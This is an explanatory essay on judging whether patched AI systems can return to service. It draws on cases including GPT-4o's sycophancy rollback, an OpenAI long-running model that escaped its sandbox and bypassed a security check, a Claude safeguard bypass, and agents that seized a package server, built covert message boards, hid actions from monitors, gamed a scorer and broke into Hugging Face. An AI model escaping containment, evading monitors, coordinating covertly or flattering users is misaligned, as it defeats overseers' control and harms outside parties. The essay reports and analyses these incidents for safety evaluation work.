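# Assessing whether a patched AI system is fit to return to service

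## What does it mean for a patched AI system to be fit for service?

When an AI system behaves badly in use, its developer may withdraw it by switching it off or by limiting what it can do and who can use it. A *patch* is any change meant to stop the failure from recurring. After patching the system, the developer has to decide whether it can *return to service*, which means being made available again to the company's own staff or to the public. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text a fragment at a time, or agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, edit files or visit websites over many steps.

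### Patches and rollbacks

A developer can patch the model itself by training it further on new examples or with new rewards. This adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that produce a language model's behaviour. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, is a much quicker patch and leaves the weights unchanged.

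Filters and monitors also don't change the model's weights. They are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read requests, replies or actions and block some of them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 after the US government learned of a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards and put export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

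The developer can also change the system's surroundings. In July 2026, after agents destabilised an internal software server, OpenAI blocked a route they could use to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Patches often mix these methods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company combined retraining, a monitor and new user controls before restoring a long-running internal model.

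Unlike a patch, a rollback restores an earlier version without fixing the faulty one. OpenAI used both remedies within two days in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

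The two remedies leave the developer with different evidence, because the older GPT-4o had a record of real use, while the newer one with an edited prompt had almost none. But a rollback can fail too, particularly for agents, whose actions can have lasting effects. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance, including how it handles stored memory, tool versions and any outside systems the agent has written to. Restoring an old model does not bring back a file the agent deleted, and some effects cannot be undone at all.

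### Why a patch differs from a corrected line of code

If a program deletes the wrong file, a programmer can find the line responsible, rewrite it and read the result. A language model has no such line, because each behaviour depends on many weights and each weight affects many behaviours. There are partial exceptions. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) describes research that has located directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with refusing a request. Strengthening such a direction makes the model refuse more, but it can also make it refuse harmless requests.

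The output also varies from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They used a setting that always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), which should give the same answer every time, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers varied with server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Rewritten arithmetic routines made all 1,000 answers identical, though in a separate speed test an improved version of them took 42 seconds, compared with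 26 for the standard software. This fix only removes variation when exactly the same input is repeated under fixed conditions, so the output may still change when a user words the request differently.

Variation between runs can determine whether an agent completes a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. A single clean run after a patch is therefore weak evidence, since the faulty version would also have produced many clean runs.

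Retraining can also change a model's behavior in contexts the developer wasn't targeting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so the company resorted to an instruction in its coding tool's prompt.

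Researchers have deliberately produced a more worrying version, called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as an open question. Emergent misalignment may be largely avoidable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that the bad behaviour appears only after the model has nearly finished learning the task, and that stopping early eliminated it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. In a second set of experiments, on medical training, early stopping avoided the spread of untruthfulness in only 67% of cases. These experiments mostly concern training on bad examples, whereas a patch normally uses good ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often patches go wrong, but they do give developers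 a reason to check a patched model for bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Changes that look beneficial when tested separately can also cause problems in combination, so a patch with several parts needs testing as a whole. In its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that several such changes may together have made the model sycophantic.

### Three claims inside "it is fixed"

Someone who announces that a system is fixed may mean that the known failure no longer occurs, that the patch introduced no new failure, or that the total rate of serious failure is now acceptable. An invented example shows how far apart these are. (There are real ones: Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.)

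Suppose a company uses an agent to organize its shared drives. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent has 60 serious failures, and in 20 of them it deletes files without permission. The company withdraws the agent and retrains it to ask before deleting anything.

To show that the known failure is gone, the company can rebuild the 20 situations and run the patched agent in each one many times, with the requests reworded. It should also run the old agent. If the old agent deletes files in only one rerun out of five, then even if the retraining had done nothing, the patched agent would get through ten reruns without deleting files about one time in nine.

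None of this would reveal a new failure. The retrained agent might refuse to delete files a user plainly asked it to delete. It might overwrite a file with a blank one, or ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. To find new failures, the company has to run both versions on the same ordinary work and look for differences, including ones nobody anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for this, and the differences it lists between one pair of models include more invented facts, more internal contradictions and less self-correction.

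Canesse and colleagues showed that broad test scores are a poor substitute for that comparison. They collected 50 harmful requests that each of several models had answered, and applied patches that steer the model's internal activity towards refusal. They then tried close variants of each harmful request, along with harmless requests that shared its wording or structure. With one method on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, correct refusals rose from 31.2% to 81.5%, while the score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell by just 0.07 points. A developer who checked only those two results would have passed the patch without seeing that the share of harmless requests the model would answer had fallen from 97.1% to 70.8%.

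Side effects also depend on the model. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), adding a learned prefix to the input cut toxic output on Llama-2-7B from 92.5% to 18.3% and lowered its MMLU score by 0.6 points. On Aya-23, the same approach cut toxic output from 88.3% to 1.7% and lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

Suppose the company's patch works perfectly, with no unauthorised deletions and no side effects. The other 40 serious failures per 10,000 tasks remain. If the company can tolerate at most 10, the agent is still unfit for service, even though the known failure is fixed. Conversely, the agent may be fit even if the patch has not eliminated the known failure, for example if one deletion remains but the total falls to six. To measure the total, the company must count every serious failure, whatever its cause, over work that resembles what the agent will do in service. It cannot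 get this count from the 20 old incidents, because it chose them for having gone wrong.

### Counting failures

The count uses a few terms from reliability engineering. A *trial* is one occasion on which the system could fail. For a chatbot it may be a single reply. For an agent it is usually better to treat a whole task as one trial, because the *trajectory*, the full sequence of actions, may be harmful even when each step looks acceptable alone. *Exposure* is the amount of use that a failure count covers, measured in trials, hours or, for cars, miles. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure, so 20 deletions in 10,000 tasks suggest a rate of about 0.2% per task. If tasks grow from one hour to ten, the rate per task may rise steeply even though the rate per hour stays the same.

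The *usage profile* is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that the system meets in service. Suppose the file agent makes unauthorised deletions only during clean-up jobs, in 2% of them, and clean-up is a tenth of its work, which gives the overall rate of 0.2%. If clean-up grows to half of its work, the overall rate rises to 1%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

A *test window* is the period or number of trials over which the developer watches the patched system before deciding whether to return it to service. Windows stated in days can mislead, since the system may handle fifty tasks in a week or fifty thousand. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more trials or operating time, and reliability statistics provides formulas for calculating how much.

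### What "fit" has to specify

The company could use these terms to write a claim that someone else can check, such as "With 95% confidence, the agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks on the accounts department's usual mix of work, with the confirmation step switched on." This claim includes a specific failure, a tolerable rate, a confidence level and a description of the service. If any of these were missing, the claim would be hard to test or easy to satisfy.

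Stating the failure includes stating its severity. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 1 task in 100 and an agent that commits a grave one in 1 task in 400 therefore both score 0.9975, but few database owners would consider them equally fit. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes. It seems wise to go further and set a separate limit for each grave failure.

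Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as an example of a tolerable error rate. AI has no agreed equivalent. The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed AI companies' published safety policies and noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

A 95% confidence level means the test would wrongly pass a system at or above the limit at most one time in twenty. This accounts for chance in the sampling but not for bias in the evaluator. In simulations for *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a naive rule for accepting updates led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 runs when the evaluator was strongly over-optimistic, and raising the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 did not change that number.

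The description of the service has to define normal operation. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) asks for an explicit acceptance criterion after any repair, since a completed repair command does not show that the service has recovered. It also warns against reporting a running agent as healthy when the channel it uses to gather evidence has failed.

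### An early framework

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out one of the first detailed plans for withdrawing and correcting a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. The plan borrowed from cybersecurity, where incident response was already routine. Its corrections included blocking particular users, limiting how often people could access the model, restricting features and permitted uses, and shutting the model down completely. The process ran from preparation through monitoring and execution to recovery. It applied only to models that the developer still controls, because nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

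They wrote only briefly about return to service, but they set a demanding standard. They said remediation should include testing that the specific failure is gone and that the repair has not caused new ones, which covers two of the three claims. They wanted a formal process for authorising redeployment, with outside auditors where possible, and an "extremely high bar", which they did not quantify, for a model that had shown it could cause catastrophe. They also warned that contracts guaranteeing uptime put pressure on developers to bring a dangerous model back early, and said contracts should make exceptions for such cases.

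Later work built mainly on the earlier stages. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discussed deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence. By March 2025, METR was listing conditions for halting deployment as a common element of company safety policies. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that developers write a safety argument before release and report to government, within 24 hours, any event that weakens a claim in it. Under that scheme, a repair would presumably have to restore the weakened claim, which is a clearer target than "fixed". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) looked at China, where providers of many public-facing generative models must pass a security assessment before release. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argued that a recovery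 should be judged by whether it leaves people able to change course afterwards, as well as by its speed.

Companies' statements have stayed vague. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition applied to training rather than service, and it did not specify which failure the safeguards had to prevent or how often that failure could still occur.

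## How have AI developers decided to bring a repaired model back?

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it went back to a version that people had already been using, so it didn't have to judge whether a repair had worked. It did have to work out why the update had passed its release checks. A year later, the company faced the harder decision of whether to let staff use an internal model again after pausing and changing it.

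### GPT-4o and the return to an earlier version

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them, and checked the result in several ways. In offline evaluations, they ran the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths and coding. Experienced staff also talked to the model to form an impression of it, which the company informally called a "vibe check". In safety evaluations, staff looked mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, they gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and examined their ratings and usage.

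The safety evaluations could stop a release, but OpenAI mostly used its measures of invented facts and deception to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward may also explain why the A/B test was so little help. Both measured whether users liked the replies, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on both. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

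Before OpenAI launched the update, the offline results looked good and the A/B users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, since testers may well have had vague doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI didn't publish how often that had happened.

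The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, though no test before release had detected it. The company began the rollback on Monday, April 28.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would be able to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B results looked good. The company was adding sycophancy evaluations to its process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes. These rules cover new releases and would presumably also apply to a corrected version of the April update, but they include no required score for such a version.

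Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wondered in his essay *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The rollback had removed the update, but OpenAI hadn't run such a test before releasing the older version either.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from an offline sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-4o that stayed in service was therefore still much more sycophantic than a model OpenAI could build within months. The card has no score for the version withdrawn in April, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the rollback helped.

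The offline score may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, and a model can learn to score well without improving as much in real use. The live figures are better evidence because they came from a random sample of actual replies.

### The long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. It allowed staff only limited, monitored use of the model, and in July the company described what had gone wrong.

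One failure happened during an internal evaluation in which the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the task's public instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions. Its test environment was supposed to block outside access, and it spent an hour finding a way around the restriction. Earlier models had given up at the same kind of barrier.

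OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cited it, so pausing the model could not stop the idea from spreading.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it bypassed the check. It explained what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its own reasoning.

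OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. When a model stops at the first obstacle in a test for shorter tasks, the test can't show what a more persistent model would try next. Many of the company's controls also examined one action at a time, and in the second case each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

The company paused internal use and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new adversarial evaluations. It trained the model further, partly because it had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session when the model seems to be getting around a restriction. It also gave users better ways to inspect a session and see what the monitor had done.

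OpenAI reported that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it published no figures. The result would be important because it would mean the tests can predict how a model behaves outside them. Even then, tests built from old incidents might not predict new kinds of failure.

The monitor also relies on the user, who reviews what happened when it pauses a session and may let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This is sensible, since permanently stopping every suspicious task would make the model hard to use. But the user also wants the task finished, and may have dismissed several false alarms that week. OpenAI described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and said it had kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. The safeguards in use by July therefore differed slightly from those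 OpenAI had tested before restoring access, and it published no comparison of the two.

### What OpenAI knew when it restored access

In the main published test, OpenAI took "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards. These safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, meaning actions that went against what the users or the company wanted. OpenAI judged all the misaligned actions they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

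OpenAI noted that in a replay of this kind the model may not attempt the same misaligned action each time, because its behaviour is partly random and the company could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. Some replays may therefore have been clean only because the model did not attempt the action. As with the file agent, only rerunning the old version could distinguish these replays from real successes.

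The company gave three examples of low-severity misses. In one, the model started a second coding session with a setting that skips approval requests, though the job didn't require that setting. In another, it searched other machines assigned to its user, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

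The third example is hard to accept as minor. That grade makes sense if OpenAI was measuring the damage done, since the command timed out and did none. But if the grade was meant to reflect what the model would attempt, the timeout shouldn't have lowered it, because the next such command may run. OpenAI did not say which method it used or who did the grading.

Several other things are missing from its account:

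- OpenAI did not give the number of replays. A small set might mean five environments or fifty, and staff might have run each of them once or a hundred times.
- It did not give failure rates before and after the changes. "Considerably more" would describe a monitor whose recall rose from 20% to 90%, and also one that went from 20% to 50% and still missed half of what it was meant to catch.
- It did not give the hours of use since access returned, or the number of tasks, so outsiders can't turn "several weeks" into a figure for exposure.
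- It did not give a threshold set in advance. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether any result of the replay would have kept the model out of use.

The phrase "have not observed" also depends on what the company was able to notice, and staff can underrate a warning they do see. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on a separate case, the evaluations that OpenAI restarted in July 2026. The company concluded in hindsight that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

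OpenAI's written procedures don't fill these gaps. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate the cause, scope and impact of a safety incident, then put longer-term solutions in place and may hold a retrospective. The section on incidents contains no test that a paused model must pass. Elsewhere, the framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The framework covers some internal uses where a model might get around oversight, so it may well have applied here. Such a document for the restored model, even with the sensitive details removed, would be more useful to an outsider than the public account.

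The decision may still have been right. OpenAI restored only limited access, for its own staff and with a monitor running, which calls for less evidence than a public release. The company may also have had figures it chose not to publish. But the published evidence supports only the claim that the new safeguards did better than the old ones in some situations where the model had failed before.

### Did the model change, or only the safeguards?

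The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the failures so openly, but he objected to what the company did next. He argued that the replay showed OpenAI had got better at catching the model, when the goal should be a model that rarely attempts such things. He doubted that the model had broken out of its test environment because it forgot an instruction. He thought it put finishing the task above its instructions, and that better memory would help with that only a little.

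The rate of misaligned actions that get through is roughly the rate at which the model attempts them multiplied by the share that the monitor misses. If a model attempts something forbidden in 4% of its tasks and the monitor misses 5% of these attempts, 0.2% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. A second model that attempts such things in only 0.8% of tasks has the same rate of uncaught failures if its monitor misses 25% of the attempts.

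On those figures the two are equally safe today. If each had a more capable successor with the same inclinations, and both successors got past their monitors half the time, the first would have uncaught failures in 2% of tasks and the second in 0.4%. This is why Mowshowitz regards monitoring as a good extra layer for a model that is plausibly well behaved, but a poor main defence for one that isn't. He thinks developers who use each incident to "patch the marginal issue over and over" are creating problems for later.

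He may be right about this model, but the published evidence doesn't settle it. The misses that OpenAI described show that the model still sometimes overstepped, in environments chosen because it had overstepped there before, but they don't show how often. OpenAI wrote that training the model to remember instructions had kept it aligned over longer runs, which would mean fewer attempts, but it gave no rate of attempts either. A count of attempts per task before and after retraining, whether or not the monitor caught them, would largely resolve the disagreement.

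OpenAI argued that because test conditions never fully match real use, a company should begin with limited and monitored use, stop when something goes wrong, build tests from what it has learned, and only then widen access. The case is decent evidence for the first part of this argument, since the evaluations had missed the failures and the company found them while few people had access. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, and whom Mowshowitz quotes, took it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its own work.

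Limited use still carries risks, though. The GitHub submission came from an internal evaluation and still had permanent effects outside the company. The argument supports starting small but doesn't establish how much problem-free use should come before the next step.

Mowshowitz accepts the method when developers use it to find and remove an underlying problem. He suggested that if incidents are frequent, developers might need to treat the whole training run as a failure and start again, though he admitted that this currently looks like an unreasonable bar. Starting again would also be expensive, and nobody has shown that it would produce a better-behaved model. The policy writer Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, instead called for "careful measurement and monitoring". OpenAI's account describes the monitoring in some detail but gives hardly any measurements. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking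 AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the policy analyst Nathan Calvin was glad OpenAI had published the account but found its calm tone out of place.

### Returns at other companies, and a later one at OpenAI

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began repeating extremist views in its replies on the social network X. In a statement reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI attributed this to a software update late on July 7 that had added some old instructions to the bot's prompt. The underlying language model had not changed. xAI switched the bot off on the afternoon of July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

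xAI staff ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see whether its behaviour changed, and identified three passages as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI deleted the added instructions and restructured the surrounding software. It then tested the complete system, partly by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the bot later became active on X again.

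xAI did not publish how many simulations it ran, how many of them Grok passed, or what result it required. Its case for the repair was still stronger in one respect than OpenAI's case for the long-running model. If removing a sentence makes the behaviour stop, a developer has good reason to think the sentence was a cause. No equivalent exists yet for a tendency spread across a model's weights.

Even so, a related failure with a different cause appeared within days. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the newer model Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's remedy was to adjust the prompts and keep watching. Replaying the threads from July 8 would probably not have revealed this problem, because it began with an innocent question and a web search.

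Anthropic's return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 involved more outside scrutiny. Researchers at Amazon had found the technique for bypassing its safeguards, and had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The export controls of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored the model on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

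Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic reported that the new filter had a block rate of over 99%, but gave neither the number of trials nor a required score. A block rate is also hard to interpret when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's case for the model's fitness relied as much on failures being minor as on their being rare. The company argued that the few replies that get past the filter may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities.

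Developers can publish more than this. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the old and new versions on the same tests, although the company had not withdrawn the model and so had no return to decide on. The share of replies that stayed within policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations involving possible delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

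The addendum also includes results that got slightly worse. The score on extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of invented answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may be partly noise, but publishing them lets readers look for side effects as well as improvements, which isn't possible with the published evidence for the long-running model.

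By September 2026, OpenAI was also setting some conditions in advance. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done additional red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The first condition required a specific result, but the second required only that more red-teaming be done, so either a large or a small effort could have met it.

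For its red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. They found flaws that the company hadn't known about, so closing the original gap would not have been enough. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A stricter condition would have required OpenAI to search again after the fixes and find nothing serious. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

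## What happened when OpenAI restarted work after an incomplete repair?

In July 2026 OpenAI repaired an internal server that its agents had taken over, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations without checking the repair well enough. Within about a day agents had reached the public internet again, and they went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was returning a testing programme to service rather than a product, but staff still had to judge whether the repair was good enough.

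### The repair and the restart

The incident centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, they could fetch packages from an internal server, which ran a commercial product called Artifactory and could reach the internet.

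OpenAI's technical report of August 26 traces the trouble to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, some had also got the server to fetch web pages for them. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server.

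The agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found an account the agents had created, along with other signs of a takeover. Over July 5 and 6, the responders blocked the route to administrator control, removed a shared credential from new workloads, limited the kinds of requests agents could send, and brought a rebuilt server online. The rebuild also wiped the message board.

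About twelve hours after the new server came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair appeared to have worked. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and just after midnight on July 8 (UTC) an agent reached a public website. That afternoon another agent started a new message board by writing messages as folder names, which required no more access than installing a package.

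*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. Three blocked attempts were very little evidence that the system could withstand so many. According to the review, about 1,200 agents found the new board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

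The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that OpenAI's scorer would check their method too. Between July 11 and 13, they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scoring, running their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so none of this improved their results.

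Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had noticed anything wrong. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, after agents had turned to its internal systems, and staff linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. For twelve days after the restart, someone at OpenAI could have honestly said that the company had seen no serious failure since the repair.

### What the diagnosis missed

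In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Eight days later, the server was down, and these findings had not reached the people leading the response.

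The events of May and June suggested a wider problem than an outage and a break-in. If those were all you knew about, it would be reasonable to close the hole, rebuild the server and check that it runs. But agents had been looking for ways out for weeks and had found more than one, so closing the latest route was little evidence that they wouldn't find another. The rebuilt server could still reach the internet, and agents could still see traces of one another's activity on it.

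The repair also did not change the conditions that had encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and many agents in the evaluation were allowed a very large amount.

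A research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board existed, and had sometimes rewarded agents for using such improvised channels. When the company reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Rebuilding the server deleted the messages but did not change the model's weights.

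It is less clear that a better diagnosis would have prevented the intrusion. The agents got out the second time through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about, and a well-informed team might have missed them too. But such a team would have had good reasons to cut off the server's internet access, remove the tasks that no model could solve, or at least watch for a new message board.

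On July 19 a different internal model, in a separate run, found a stored signing key and some code from the earlier attack in the server's files and used them to regain administrator control. A repair therefore has to deal with whatever the faulty agents left in the environment, even when the next model to run there had no part in the original failure.

### The public wikis and the restored model

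In September 2026, researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI agents had also used public wikis as message boards. The report came two months after the July restart, but most of the activity took place before the restart. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on May 11 and began posting on a dormant German wiki on May 24. They made about 13,000 edits there in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22, and returned for a final burst of activity on July 1 and 2.

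All of this happened before the repair of July 5 and 6, so it isn't evidence that the repair failed. The repair would not have stopped these agents, since they had permission to browse the web and didn't need the package server to reach it. Researchers think they were a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes later discoveries, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki between May and July. Some of those edits could have been made after the repair.

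The wikis may still be relevant to the diagnosis. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits ended abruptly after visits connected with OpenAI web addresses. The Nightingale researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, some OpenAI staff knew in June, about two weeks before the server failed, that agents were building message boards for themselves. This remains a guess because OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wikis.

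There is also no evidence that the long-running model OpenAI restored to internal use earlier that summer took part in the attack. OpenAI's reports on the incident never connect it to Internal Model 1, a similar-sounding model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and that only a few staff could use. If anything, the dates suggest that the two are different models, because OpenAI announced the long-running model's mathematical result in May and only began the training runs that led to Internal Model 1 during May and June.

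The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling to the public. It had a smaller role, but its agents posted on the message board, ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

### What the later tests imply for a return

GPT-5.6 Sol did these things without the protections in the customer product. There, the system prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers block dangerous requests, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had left these protections out of the evaluation to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

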